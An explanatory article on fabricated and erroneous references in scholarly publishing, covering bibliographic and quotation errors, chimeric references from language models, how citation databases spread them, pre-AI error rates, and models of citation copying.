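# Fabricated references in the scholarly record: errors before AI, machine-made references since, and their effects

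## What a reference is for, and the ways it can be wrong

A fabricated reference is an entry in a paper's reference list for a work that does not exist. People produced such entries long before chatbots, through careless copying and sometimes fraud. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, language models have produced them too, and a growing number have reached journals, preprints (papers posted online without peer review) and the databases that index both. The scholarly record already contained many ordinary errors, such as misspelt names, wrong page numbers, and real papers cited for claims they do not contain.

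A reference list lets readers trace a claim to the evidence for it. A number, or a name and date, in the text points to an entry in the list, which gives the author, title, journal and year needed to find the source. The list also credits the people who did the earlier work. Databases count the entries, and decisions about hiring, promotion and funding depend partly on those citation counts. A false entry can therefore waste a reader's time and credit the wrong person.

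Many references also include an identifier. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that a registration agency assigns to a publication, and it should work as a link to the publication's page. Its opening characters identify whoever registered it, usually the publisher, so DOIs from one publisher tend to start the same way. A PMID is the serial number of a record in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers.

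### One reference, spoiled four ways

In July 2021, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov used the term "tortured phrases" for the odd wording they kept finding in scientific papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" where a specialist would write "artificial intelligence". They suspected that software had rewritten or generated the text. Many of their examples came from the engineering journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Without the subtitle, a correct reference to their work reads: Cabanac, G., Labbé, C. and Magazinov, A. (2021). Tortured phrases. Preprint, arXiv.

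A bibliographic error gets some detail of a real work wrong, and this preprint has already been cited with one. Duane, Ashley and Larkin (2026), in *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices*, listed it with the right authors and year but gave the journal as *Nature*, although Cabanac never published it in any journal. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that the DOI did not lead to the preprint either, and that Cabanac found out only because Google Scholar notified him of a new citation to a work he did not recognise as his own. Duane told them that the entry was a corrupted citation originally suggested by a language model. The calculator paper's journal corrected it in March 2026. A title search exposes this kind of error quickly, because the real preprint comes up with different details.

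A quotation error is the citation of a real work for a claim that the work does not support. The dental paper's entry also appears to be one. The paper cites it to support a sentence about ChatGPT's weaknesses in sustainability assessments, for instance that it may overlook less-cited datasets. But Cabanac and colleagues posted their preprint, which is about strange phrases in published papers, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Replacing "Nature" with "preprint" would correct the entry without fixing this mismatch. A database lookup would not catch it, so someone has to compare the cited work with the sentence that cites it.

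Quotation errors can do far more harm than a wrong page number. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. When Leung and colleagues examined the letter's 608 citations in 2017, 72.2% used it as evidence that patients treated with opioids rarely became addicted, and 80.8% did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. The letter is real, so checking that it exists would not have revealed these errors.

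Now suppose the entry read: Cabanac, G. and Labbé, C. (2022). Tortured phrases and synthetic abstracts in engineering journals. *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, 90. No such article exists. But Cabanac and Labbé are real and write together, the term "tortured phrases" is theirs, and they investigated this journal. It had reached volume 83 by June 2021, so volume 90 is about right for 2022. This is a chimeric reference, which *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) defines as one whose parts are individually plausible, and partly come from real publications, but together describe a publication that does not exist. A title search returns nothing, or a near match that a hurried reader might accept. The contents page of volume 90 shows that the article is not there.

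Real examples look much the same. Naddaf and Quill examine an AI-generated reference to a 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments by Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider does work on such treatments and has published with Abel and Weisz, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs but doesn't lead to a paper.

In the following reference, the authors, the paper and the journal are all invented: Brandt, E. and Tolley, R. (2020). Word substitution in machine-written manuscripts. *Journal of Manuscript Authenticity*, 14(2), 88–103. Every search for them should find nothing. This often makes a wholly invented reference easy to detect, but searches for real works can also find nothing.

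| Check by hand | Bibliographic error | Quotation error | Chimeric reference | Wholly invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the DOI, if there is one | Fails if the DOI is the wrong detail; otherwise shows the true details | Finds nothing wrong | Usually fails or leads to another work; a borrowed DOI can hide the problem | Fails or leads to another work |
| Search for the title | Real work appears, with different details | Finds nothing wrong | Near match or no match | No match |
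| Look in the journal volume | Work is missing if the journal, volume or year is wrong | Finds nothing wrong | Work is missing | Work, or the whole journal, is missing |
| Read the cited work beside the claim | May well support the claim | Exposes the error | Nothing to read | Nothing to read |

A DOI that works does not prove that a reference is real, and genuine references can have broken DOIs. Morley, in *The fake citation landscape*, shows a published reference to a thyroid nodule study that does not seem to exist, with a DOI that leads to a completely different article. He also shows a real clinical trial on tooth bleaching with a DOI that fails. (Morley works for Grounded AI, which sells citation checking, but anyone can look these examples up.) Worse, İlter found two chimeric references that carried the correct identifier of the work they distort. One cites a real paper called Self-Refine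 but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title, and looking up the identifier seems to confirm the reference.

An automated comparison of authors can miss most chimeric references. İlter's flagged only two of the nine in a set of survey papers. Five of the others had titles so altered that the search did not find the real work, and the program classed the remaining two as harmless variations of a title. Reading the entries exposed the ones it missed. One person judged the entries with help from an AI assistant, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but the individual cases are easy to follow.

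An unmatched reference is one that an automated check cannot find, and it may still be real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, treats a missing match only as a reason to look further, since gaps in an index, unusual formatting or a misread title can cause one. When İlter reviewed by hand 326 references that the automated pass had left in doubt, 13 turned out to be fabricated and 19 were real works missing from the indexes. Most of the rest were real works that the program had failed to recognise, or blog posts and technical reports.

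Researchers also define "hallucinated" differently. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential details, which would include the dental paper's entry. *Testing Our Foundations* requires that repeated manual searches find no corresponding publication, which would exclude that entry. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a model inventing a paper and garbling the details of a real one.

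The choice of definition greatly changes the numbers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted the model-written references it could not verify by how closely they resembled a real record. It labelled 58.3% "probable real", meaning likely real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for a match. Another 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, 4.7% loosely resembled real work, and only 6.0% resembled nothing in the index. The paper calls all of them hallucinated, so readers who take that word to mean "nonexistent" will greatly overestimate how many of the references don't exist.

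An entry also doesn't show who or what made it. İlter notes that a language model could produce a chimeric reference, but that some of the same mistakes could come from an author working from memory or a reference manager filled from a faulty source. In 2021, Cabanac and colleagues already listed citations of nonexistent literature among their warning signs. "Fabricated" therefore describes only the entry, not anyone's intent.

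### How references travel

Authors commonly keep their references in a reference manager, a program that stores the details of papers and formats the reference list. Those details may come from a publisher's page, another paper's list, a chatbot, or Google Scholar, whose "Cite" button exports records to several of these programs. If a saved record is wrong, the error can recur in every paper where the author cites that work. A language model can also introduce errors into a correct list. Naddaf and Quill point out that authors in a rush may ask one to format their references and not notice that it has reworded titles, changed DOIs or added entries.

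After acceptance, the publisher typically registers the paper with Crossref, an agency that issues DOIs for scholarly work. Crossref's members must link the references on their own pages by DOI, but sending Crossref the reference list is optional (Crossref, *Linking references is different from registering references*). If a reference in the list has no DOI, Crossref tries to find one. By May 2026, Crossref had more than two billion citation links (Crossref, 2026). Publishers supplied nearly half of them, and Crossref's automatic matching produced the rest. Close to half of Crossref's records still had no references, or too little information to link them.

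Crossref keeps references that fail to match and periodically tries them again, as its *Retrieving identifiers for deposited references* describes. This is sensible for a real paper whose DOI is registered late. But Crossref also keeps and retries fabricated references, and a failed match alone doesn't distinguish them from real ones.

References can also be checked mechanically by looking up the identifier each one gives in PubMed or Crossref and comparing the record with the details in the reference list. Columbia University researchers used this comparison to audit biomedical papers, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports. They classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of four databases, and as a reference error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong.

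OpenAlex, a free catalogue of about 322 million works, takes reference lists from Crossref, PubMed and other sources, and sometimes from the PDFs of open-access papers. OpenAlex's *Citations* describes how it matches each reference to a work, first by DOI and then by other details, which is less reliable. OpenAlex drops references to works that are not in its catalogue, so a fabricated reference should disappear at this point. But the librarian Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, points out that if the matching is too loose, the program may attach the false reference to a real paper with a similar title and count it as a citation of that paper.

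Google Scholar handles unmatched references differently. When a paper's reference list mentions something the service has not found online, it can create a record from the mention alone. Google Scholar's *Search Help* says these results are marked "citation" and cannot be clicked. Such a citation-only entry has a title, usually some authors, and a count of the papers that cite it, but no document behind it. Tay doubts that every unmatched reference gets an entry and suspects there is a threshold, perhaps several papers citing the same thing.

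These entries exist for good reasons. Harzing (2022), in *Google Scholar: Stray citations*, notes that most books and software appear this way, including her own research monograph. But a misspelt reference gets a second record in the same way, separate from the real one, and a fabricated reference can get a record that looks just like that of an old book nobody has scanned. Google Scholar says that corrections usually take six to nine months to appear, and sometimes more than a year.

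Databases also add errors. Harzing found more than 100 stray records in the Web of Science, a commercial index, for two editions of one management book. Many of the citing papers had the title right, and the misspellings seemed to come from the index's data entry staff. An error in a database record is therefore weak evidence that the citing paper contains the same error.

### Why a language model can write a reference to nothing

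A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it and repeats. References are unusually easy to continue this way because they are so regular. After "Cabanac, G.", the name Labbé is likely, followed by a title about fake papers, a journal that publishes on that subject and a plausible volume number. Each step can be reasonable and the result can still be a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Without a search tool, the model doesn't look up the finished reference. It may get a famous paper's details right because they occurred together so many times in the training text, which contains much less about an obscure paper.

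The old errors and the new ones therefore end up in the same lists and pass through the same databases. Judging the damage requires knowing how often each kind occurs, whether later authors copy it, and how it affects the people and programs that rely on the literature. The most conspicuous errors need not be the most harmful. A search can reveal that a paper doesn't exist, but finding a quotation error requires reading the cited work.

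## Hand-checked samples: how often references were wrong before AI

In 1985 de Lacey, Record and Wade published what was probably the first count of how often medical papers misreport the works they cite. They drew 300 citations at random from articles in six journals, including the *BMJ*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and compared each one with its source. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reports that the source did not support the citing sentence in 15% of cases, and that the three researchers considered 6.3% "seriously misleading".

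De Lacey and colleagues called an error major if the citing sentence seriously misrepresented the source or bore no resemblance to it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, repeat one of their examples, a claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. The sources cited for this claim did not mention the syndrome. An error was minor if it left the source's meaning more or less intact, as when a citing sentence referred to "42 patients" but the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

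Dozens of teams have since repeated the exercise, usually with journals in their own specialty. Baethge and Jergas combined the results of 46 of these studies into a single estimate in a meta-analysis, which covered 32,074 quotations in articles from 1984 to 2022. In this literature, a "quotation" is any passage that cites a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. Almost all of the articles are older than ChatGPT, so language models can't explain the errors in them.

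Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors made up 8.0% of quotations. The total also includes some secondary quotations, where an author cites, for example, a review article for a finding from a different paper. Many researchers count these as errors because the reader doesn't find the original evidence and the wrong people get the credit.

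In a 2020 study of citations to psychiatric articles, Baethge rated 21% of the wrong quotations as highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible. But a claim backed by a wrong quotation can still be true for other reasons, and Baethge and Jergas found little firm evidence on how much these errors harm science.

The error rate has not visibly improved in four decades. When Baethge and Jergas plotted it against the years that the studies covered, the trend line was flat (p = 0.85). But the estimate comes from 46 very different studies and is imprecise. Its confidence interval includes anything from a fall of roughly two-thirds in the odds of an error since 1984 to a doubling.

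### One in four, or one in six?

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had put the error rate at 25.4%. Nearly all of the difference comes from a change in the denominator, not from authors becoming more careful.

A paper often cites the same reference several times, for different claims. In one dermatology survey, the checkers selected 240 references, which the papers cited 392 times in total, and found 70 errors. That is 29.2 errors per 100 references, but only 17.9% of the citations were wrong. Most of the early studies reported errors per 100 references and called the figure a percentage. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, pointed out that it isn't one, because it divides the number of wrong citations by the number of references.

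Mogull recalculated the error rate for 15 studies by dividing the number of errors by quotations rather than references, which lowered it from 24.1 errors per 100 references to 14.5% of quotations. Ten of the studies had not reported how many quotations they covered, so Mogull assumed 1.66 per reference, the average in four studies that had counted both. Baethge and Jergas made a similar adjustment in 2025, using 1.56 quotations per reference. This lowered the error rate for the 28 studies in their first review from 25.4% to 17.0%.

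| Estimate | Studies | Errors divided by | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | References, in most cases | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| The same studies, recalculated in 2025 | 28 | Quotations, partly estimated | 17.0% | Not reported |
| Mogull, 2017 (leaves out secondary quotations) | 15 | Quotations, partly estimated | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | Quotations, partly estimated | 16.9% | 8.0% |
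| Those that needed the adjustment | 22 | Quotations, estimated | 12.7% | 6.1% |
| Those that did not | 24 | As reported | 21.5% | 10.5% |

The last two rows suggest that the adjustment overcorrects. An ophthalmology survey, for example, took 200 references, reported the result for the first quotation of each, and found 50 errors, which is 25% of the quotations it reported on. Mogull divided the 50 errors by an estimated 332 quotations and got 15.1%, although the extra 132 quotations could not have added any errors to the count.

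Other surveys recorded only the worst error for each reference. This seems more likely to make the final estimate too low than too high, since a reference with two wrong quotations adds two to the count of quotations but only one to the count of errors. Mogull suspected the opposite, that it made the estimate slightly too high. The 24 studies may also differ from the other 22 in other ways, so 21.5% isn't necessarily the right figure. But Baethge and Jergas also think their figure is more likely too low than too high. One in six is a reasonable central figure for medicine, and if it is wrong, it is probably too low.

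The choice also matters when comparing these errors with fabricated references, which auditors usually count per entry in the reference list. Counting by entry, Jergas and Baethge calculated in 2015 that a typical medical article with 50 references would contain about six that completely fail to support the claim.

### Why the studies differ so much

Individual results vary widely around these averages. Baethge and Jergas calculated that another study of the same kind could find an error rate from 5% to 46%. Mogull's recalculated rates range from 4.1% for a survey of psychiatry journals to 34.2% for one of orthopaedic journals.

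Surveys of the same field can give very different error rates, so the eightfold gap between orthopaedics and psychiatry is not a reliable measure of how much more carefully psychiatrists cite. A second orthopaedic survey, from about two years later and with very similar methods, found an error rate of 17.9%, roughly half that of the first. Two journals appeared in both surveys, and their error rates changed little. The American volume of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* went from 22.8% to 20.0%, and the British volume from 15.8% to 16.2%. Mogull therefore thinks the difference between the two surveys may come from the other journals each team happened to choose.

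The checkers also have to make judgements. One of the surveys counted it as a minor error when a paper stated that vitamin A levels in the blood have no association with cancer but cited a study that looked only at breast cancer. Another reader might let that pass. Researchers measure agreement between checkers with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The average across seven studies was 0.73, which is good, but the only study in the 2015 review that reported kappa separately for minor errors found just 0.26. The rate of major errors is therefore more reliable, because two people who read the same source usually agree on whether it mentions, for example, Korsakoff's syndrome.

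### Other fields

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations from *Nature*, *Science* and three other prestigious general science journals. They found errors in 25% and noted that this matched the rates in other fields.

The match is weaker than it looks, because about half of the faulty citations, 12.9% of the sample, fell into a category called "impossible to substantiate", as Times Higher Education reported. Cumberledge gave the example of a one-sentence methods section in which the authors say they used the same methods as another paper. A reader can look up the other paper but can't tell whether the authors followed it. It is fair to call this vague writing, but the authors haven't misreported their source. In another 8.5% of the sample the source did not support the claim, and in 3.6% it supported the claim only in part.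 Together these make up about 12% of the citations checked, somewhat below the medical average.

Smith and Cumberledge later worked with Benjamin Riley to check citations in five leading history journals and found that 24.27% did not support the claim they were cited for, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*. They thought the true rate was probably higher, because some of historians' citation styles made sources hard to check.

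Quotations in library science journals were no more reliable. In *Giving Credit*, Genzinger and Wills checked 122 quotations from three such journals of 2013 and judged 30.3% questionable. Only 9.8% had no support at all in the source, and most of the other questionable ones were ambiguous. One article claimed that libraries need not change certain catalogue records, citing a paper that had called for "minimal" changes. Genzinger and Wills also describe earlier checks in ecology, where 54% of 124 statements had full support, and in physical geography, where about 81% of 120 did. Some of the variation surely comes from how strict the checkers were.

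Checkers can also miss support that is there. Genzinger and Wills read a long article very carefully for a reported "doubling in usage" of e-books but never found it, and the citation gave no page number. Cumberledge mentioned a citation of an old 1,000-page medical textbook that supported the claim, though confirming this took much searching.

### Wrong names, years and page numbers

Bibliographic errors are even more common than quotation errors. For a review that has become a standard source, Wager and Middleton searched the medical literature up to 2006–07 and found 66 surveys of reference accuracy. The median survey found errors in the bibliographic details of 38% of references, and the median rate of quotation errors was 20%, according to *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of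 medical evidence. Each survey counts equally towards a median, whether it checked 100 references or 2,000, so these figures can differ from the share of all references with an error.

Error rates also vary a lot between journals. Raja and Cooper, in *How accurate are the references in Emergency Medical Journal?*, examined all 2,561 references in that journal's 2003 articles and found errors in 19%. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, examined a single issue of an Indian journal of children's surgery and found errors in 29 of the 106 references that could be checked, most often in authors' names. Across the surveys that Genzinger and Wills reviewed, the error rate ranged from 8% to 66.7%. Those surveys also counted errors differently, with some treating a wrong year as a major error and others as a minor one.

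Most of these errors are only a nuisance. *A case study in reference list accuracy*, which looked at fashion scholarship, also found that errors in references to journal articles usually didn't stop anyone from finding the article. But misspelt names deprive people of credit and can make a search fail. In four cases, Genzinger and Wills found an article immediately by searching for its title, but the search failed when they added the author's name as the citing paper had spelt it.

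Unlike quotation errors, these errors seem to respond to simple measures. Between 1990 and 1994 the error rate in the *Canadian Journal of Anaesthesia* fell from 48% to 22%, probably because the journal began requiring authors to submit the first page of every work they cited. That rule would also stop most fabricated references, since a fabricated work has no first page. It would do much less about quotation errors, because an author can copy the first page of a paper without reading the rest.

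### References that nobody could find

Before anyone had counted these errors systematically, F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that cited sources might be misquoted, unreliable "and occasionally even imaginary". Researchers have since measured misquotation many times, but there seems to be no good count of imaginary sources from before 2022.

Quotation studies could hardly have measured how often references pointed to nonexistent works, because checkers need the source to judge whether it supports a claim. In their 2015 review, Jergas and Baethge subtracted references that were too faulty to trace from the totals, if the original researchers had not already done so. This is the right procedure for measuring quotation errors, but it excludes references to nonexistent works.

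Genzinger and Wills describe a review by Booth of 36 studies of medical journals, covering literature up to 2004, which found that few references had "fatal flaws" that made the source unfindable. Genzinger and Wills also checked the details of 472 references and eventually found all the articles. But they had restricted the sample to articles they could get through their local library system, and had replaced 14 that they couldn't. Any nonexistent article would have been replaced too, so their result is almost no evidence of how often references were fabricated. The 14 came from a variety of lesser-known library and archival journals and were probably real.

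One article in their sample took a long time to find because its authors had published it under two titles, once as a book chapter and once as a journal article. The reference combined the chapter's title with the journal's name. It looks much like a chimeric reference, but the work exists and a person probably mixed up the two records.

Other counts of missing references are larger, but they include sources that may still exist. Mohta could not verify 8 of 114 references, and most of the 8 were to textbooks and other publications that are harder to obtain than journal articles. Ott, in *Reference Hygiene and Death on the Internet*, tried to retrieve all 2,424 references from a surgical journal in 2019 and 2020, and could not get a usable source for 357 of them, or 14.7%. That figure greatly overstates the rate of fabrication before AI, because it includes links to the wrong article, pages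 that offered only an abstract or the citation itself, and dead links, which are poor evidence of fabrication because web pages often disappear.

Fabricated references existed before language models. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", which Kroonenberg had come across in a journal's instructions to authors. Neither the article nor the journal cited for it exists, yet the Web of Science had recorded almost 400 citations of it, according to Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017). This is one conspicuous case that somebody happened to notice, so we can't use it to estimate how common fabricated references were.

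### Why small samples miss rare errors

Hand-checking works well for common errors. If 17% of quotations are wrong, a random sample of 300 will usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true rate, which is accurate enough to show a serious problem.

The same sample is nearly useless for rare errors. If one reference in 1,000 is fabricated, a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of containing none. Even finding one would not establish whether the true rate was one in 300 or one in 5,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, checkers would need about 3,000 references. The median study in the 2025 meta-analysis covered 235, and Smith and Cumberledge took two months to do their checking.

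A computer can search for the titles of millions of references, but its own errors limit how low a rate of fabrication it can detect. In *Accuracy of Cited References*, Buchanan looked up more than 5,400 references from chemistry journals in two citation databases. Depending on the database and the journal, between 1.2% and 6.9% failed to link to the article they cited, often because of data-entry mistakes. If fabricated references make up 0.1% of the total, they are hard to pick out among failures like these.

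*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of references in several large collections of papers, has the same difficulty. The share of references that its automated search could not match stayed fairly stable until late 2022, and the researchers treat that share as their method's error rate. This is a sensible way to detect a later rise, but the baseline also includes any references that people fabricated before then, so it cannot show how many there were.

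The best evidence that fabricated references were rare before AI comes from combining automated checks with searches by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 113,588 references in computing education papers from 2021 to early 2026. Automated checks produced 239 candidates. Another 225 were references that a program had flagged for apparently wrong authors and people had then reviewed. The researchers searched online by hand for all 464. Every reference they confirmed as fabricated came from a paper published in 2025 or 2026. They found none in the papers from 2021 and 2022, which were written almost entirely before ChatGPT.

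That zero came from a narrow search. The program looked only for references that matched a paper from the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing publisher, but listed the wrong authors, and for unmatched references that named a computing education venue. It would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal. The researchers also counted a reference as fabricated only when they had clear proof. Still, they found fabricated references in the later papers using the same program and standard of proof. If such references had been anywhere near as common in 2021 as bibliographic or quotation errors were, some should have turned up.

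## How copied errors spread: a model and traced cases

Hand-checked samples show how common errors are, but not how they got into the reference lists. An author may have misread the original or copied someone else's mistake. In 2002 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury of the University of California, Los Angeles, realised that misprints could help distinguish the two. Two people who both get a page number wrong will rarely make the same mistake. When dozens of papers contain the same misprint, most of their authors probably copied it.

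Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, tried this on a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The citation database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), the forerunner of today's Web of Science, listed 4,301 citations of the paper. Of these, 196 had the wrong volume, page or year, but they contained only 45 different misprints, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

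### Estimating the share of copied references

The simplest estimate assumes that the 45 authors who each introduced a new misprint took the details from the original paper. The other 196 − 45 = 151 authors repeated an existing misprint and so presumably copied it. On this assumption, the share who took their details from the original is 45/196, or about 0.23.

That calculation uses only the citations with misprints, about one in 22. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, explain that the result should hold for the others too, because someone who copies a reference without checking it copies a misprinted entry as readily as a correct one. The misprints just make the copying visible. Each original misprint led to 3.4 copies on average (151/45). If correct entries led to just as many, then one reference in every 4.4 came from the original paper, which is again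 23%.

But people who copy can also make new mistakes, so some of the 45 may have been copying too. To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model with five quantities:

- N is the number of citations.
- T is the number of citations with a misprint.
- D is the number of different misprints.
- R is the share of authors who take the details from the original paper.
- M is the chance that an author introduces a new misprint.

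In the model, each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work. The author takes the details from the original work with probability R, and otherwise copies the citing paper's entry. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability M.

The next citation can therefore be wrong in two ways. The author may make a new misprint, which has probability M. Or the author may copy (probability 1 − R), add no new misprint (1 − M), and happen to copy an entry that is already wrong (T/N). Adding these together, the chance that the next citation is wrong is

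M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

Suppose the share of wrong citations has settled down. Then the next citation is as likely to be wrong as the earlier ones were, so this expression must equal T/N. Rearranging gives

T/N = M / (R + M − RM)

Each distinct misprint began as one new mistake, so M is about D/N. For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper that is 45/4,301, or roughly one new misprint per 96 citations. With R = 1, meaning everyone used the original, the formula predicts only those 45 misprints. With R = 0.2, the denominator is about 0.208 and T/N is about 0.050, so the model predicts 216 misprints, compared with 196 in the database. The R that gives exactly 196 is 0.22, very close to the simple estimate.

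The share of wrong citations takes a long time to settle because the first few citations are usually right, and people copy those too. Correcting for this multiplies the prediction by 1 − 1/N^(R + M − RM). With R = 0.2, the prediction falls from 216 to about 178. The real figure lies between the two, and the correction lowers the best estimate of R to 0.17.

In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), Simkin and Roychowdhury extended the analysis to twelve well-known papers. Their simulations gave values of R from 0.10 to 0.49 for individual papers. Most of the papers had fewer than 80 misprints, so chance alone could produce this spread, and in a statistical test the data were consistent with R = 0.2 for all twelve. The combined data gave a median R of 0.18 and a 95% probability that R was below 0.34. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other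 papers' reference lists.

One of the twelve papers had 263 misprints, more than the corrected formula predicts for any value of R, although about 5% of simulations with R = 0.2 produced at least that many. Another way to estimate R uses how unevenly the misprints are distributed, with a few appearing very often and most only once or twice. For some papers, this method gives an impossible negative R. Simkin and Roychowdhury preferred to estimate R from the total number of misprints because the total is much more sensitive to R when R is small.

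All twelve papers are also famous, so the 70–90% figure applies to heavily cited papers and is too high for the literature as a whole. A little-cited paper has few reference lists to copy from, and its readers are more likely to have found it directly. Allowing for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury calculated that about four of the first ten authors to cite a paper would have used the original. For papers in *Physical Review D*, they calculated that an average of about one in three citing authors would have done so.

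### Objections

The 2002 paper made the bolder claim that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it. *New Scientist* reported this as proof of sloppiness. *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), pointed out that a copied typing error, though unfortunate, doesn't mean that the paper went unread. The post's author had often read a paper one day and looked up its citation details elsewhere on another.

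Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated this. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as writing one from the original, so someone who had the original had little reason to copy. Someone who used a misprinted reference to track down the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. They also counted anyone who had consulted a trusted database as a reader. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on what people probably do. By 2005 they had conceded that they could not rigorously prove that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper, and they stated their main result as the share of citations that were copied. The misprints are good evidence of copying but much weaker evidence about reading, which is better studied by asking people. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* describes a 2018 survey by Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos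 in which more than three quarters of authors admitted to reading only parts of papers they had cited.

Another objection is that some misprints are much likelier than others, so people might make the same one independently. The first paper wrongly put the number of ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong at 10,000, when it is 36. The 2005 paper used a more sensible figure of over fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. A misprint with a one-in-50 probability should appear about four times among 196 misprints, but the most common one appeared 78 times. Without copying, about 40% of the people who made a misprint would have had to make that same one independently.

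The most common misprint gives the page as 118 instead of 1181, and it may have come partly from the database. In a mailing-list message that shares the paper's title, *Read before you cite!*, Stegmann (2002) reported looking up five of the articles that supposedly contained it. Two did, but the other three had the correct page, so the error must have entered in the database. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 misprinted citations in the original articles and found that 16, or 18%, were correct there. They dismissed this as tolerable noise. Stegmann's sample of five is too small to show that the rate was much higher for this misprint, but the misprint makes up so much of the total that it is worth testing the estimate without it. Leaving it out removes 78 misprints and one of the 45 varieties, and raises the simple estimate of R from 0.23 to 0.37.

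Authors also repeat their own mistakes from one paper to the next. Simkin and Roychowdhury tried two ways of allowing for this, and each raised the estimate to 0.29.

| Treatment of the Kosterlitz and Thouless misprints | Misprints (T) | Different misprints (D) | D/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything in the database | 196 | 45 | 0.23 |
| Count repeats in papers with a shared author once | 157 | 45 | 0.29 |
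| Treat authors who repeat their own misprint as using the original | 196 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Leave out the commonest misprint | 118 | 44 | 0.37 |

None of these changes brings R close to 1. The exact share of copied references is uncertain, but most references to famous papers still appear to be copies.

Wrong words are harder to explain as coincidence than wrong digits. Mindwise gives the example of a 1979 psychology paper by Rosenthal, "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results". A 2012 editorial called it "An introduction to the file drawer problem", and 21 other papers then used the same wrong title, surely not all independently. In an older study that Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, Broadus looked at 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book had got wrong. Thirty-four of them, or 23%, repeated the book's error. That is well below 70–90%,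 but Broadus could not detect copying when the copied reference had the correct title.

The same is true of most copying, since most references contain no misprint that would reveal it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research*, a 2026 study, tries to detect copying without misprints by comparing the wording of papers and the overlap between their reference lists. It looks for authors who learned of a work from an intermediate paper that they don't cite.

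### Copying makes cited papers more cited

If authors find references in other papers' lists, a paper that already has many citations will tend to gain more. Simkin and Roychowdhury tested how large this effect could be with a deliberately crude model. Each scientist in the model picks three papers at random, cites them, and also copies about a quarter of their references. All papers are equally good. About one paper in 600 collects more than 500 citations, which would be about 40 of the 24,000 papers that *Physical Review D* published from 1975 to 1994, and the actual number was 44. If the scientists had chosen every reference at random, the chance of even one paper reaching 500 citations would have been practically zero.

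A high citation count can therefore build up without many people independently judging the work, which matters when the work is wrong or the claim attached to it is weak. Quality may still play a part, because a model in which better papers attract more citations could fit the same data.

### How citation turned a weak claim into an accepted fact

Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, traced one such claim through the medical literature on inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the claim, and the 675 citations they used to support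 their statements about it.

Only ten of the papers at the centre of the analysis reported experiments that tested whether these molecules were there. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim but had serious technical weaknesses, such as not reporting how many muscle fibres were affected. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. The other seven patients had five or fewer affected fibres, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres.

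The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten, and the six critical papers received 6%. Two of the neglected papers came from the same group as the four popular ones, so loyalty to a laboratory doesn't explain the difference. Later authors rarely mentioned the critical results, and nobody published a rebuttal of them.

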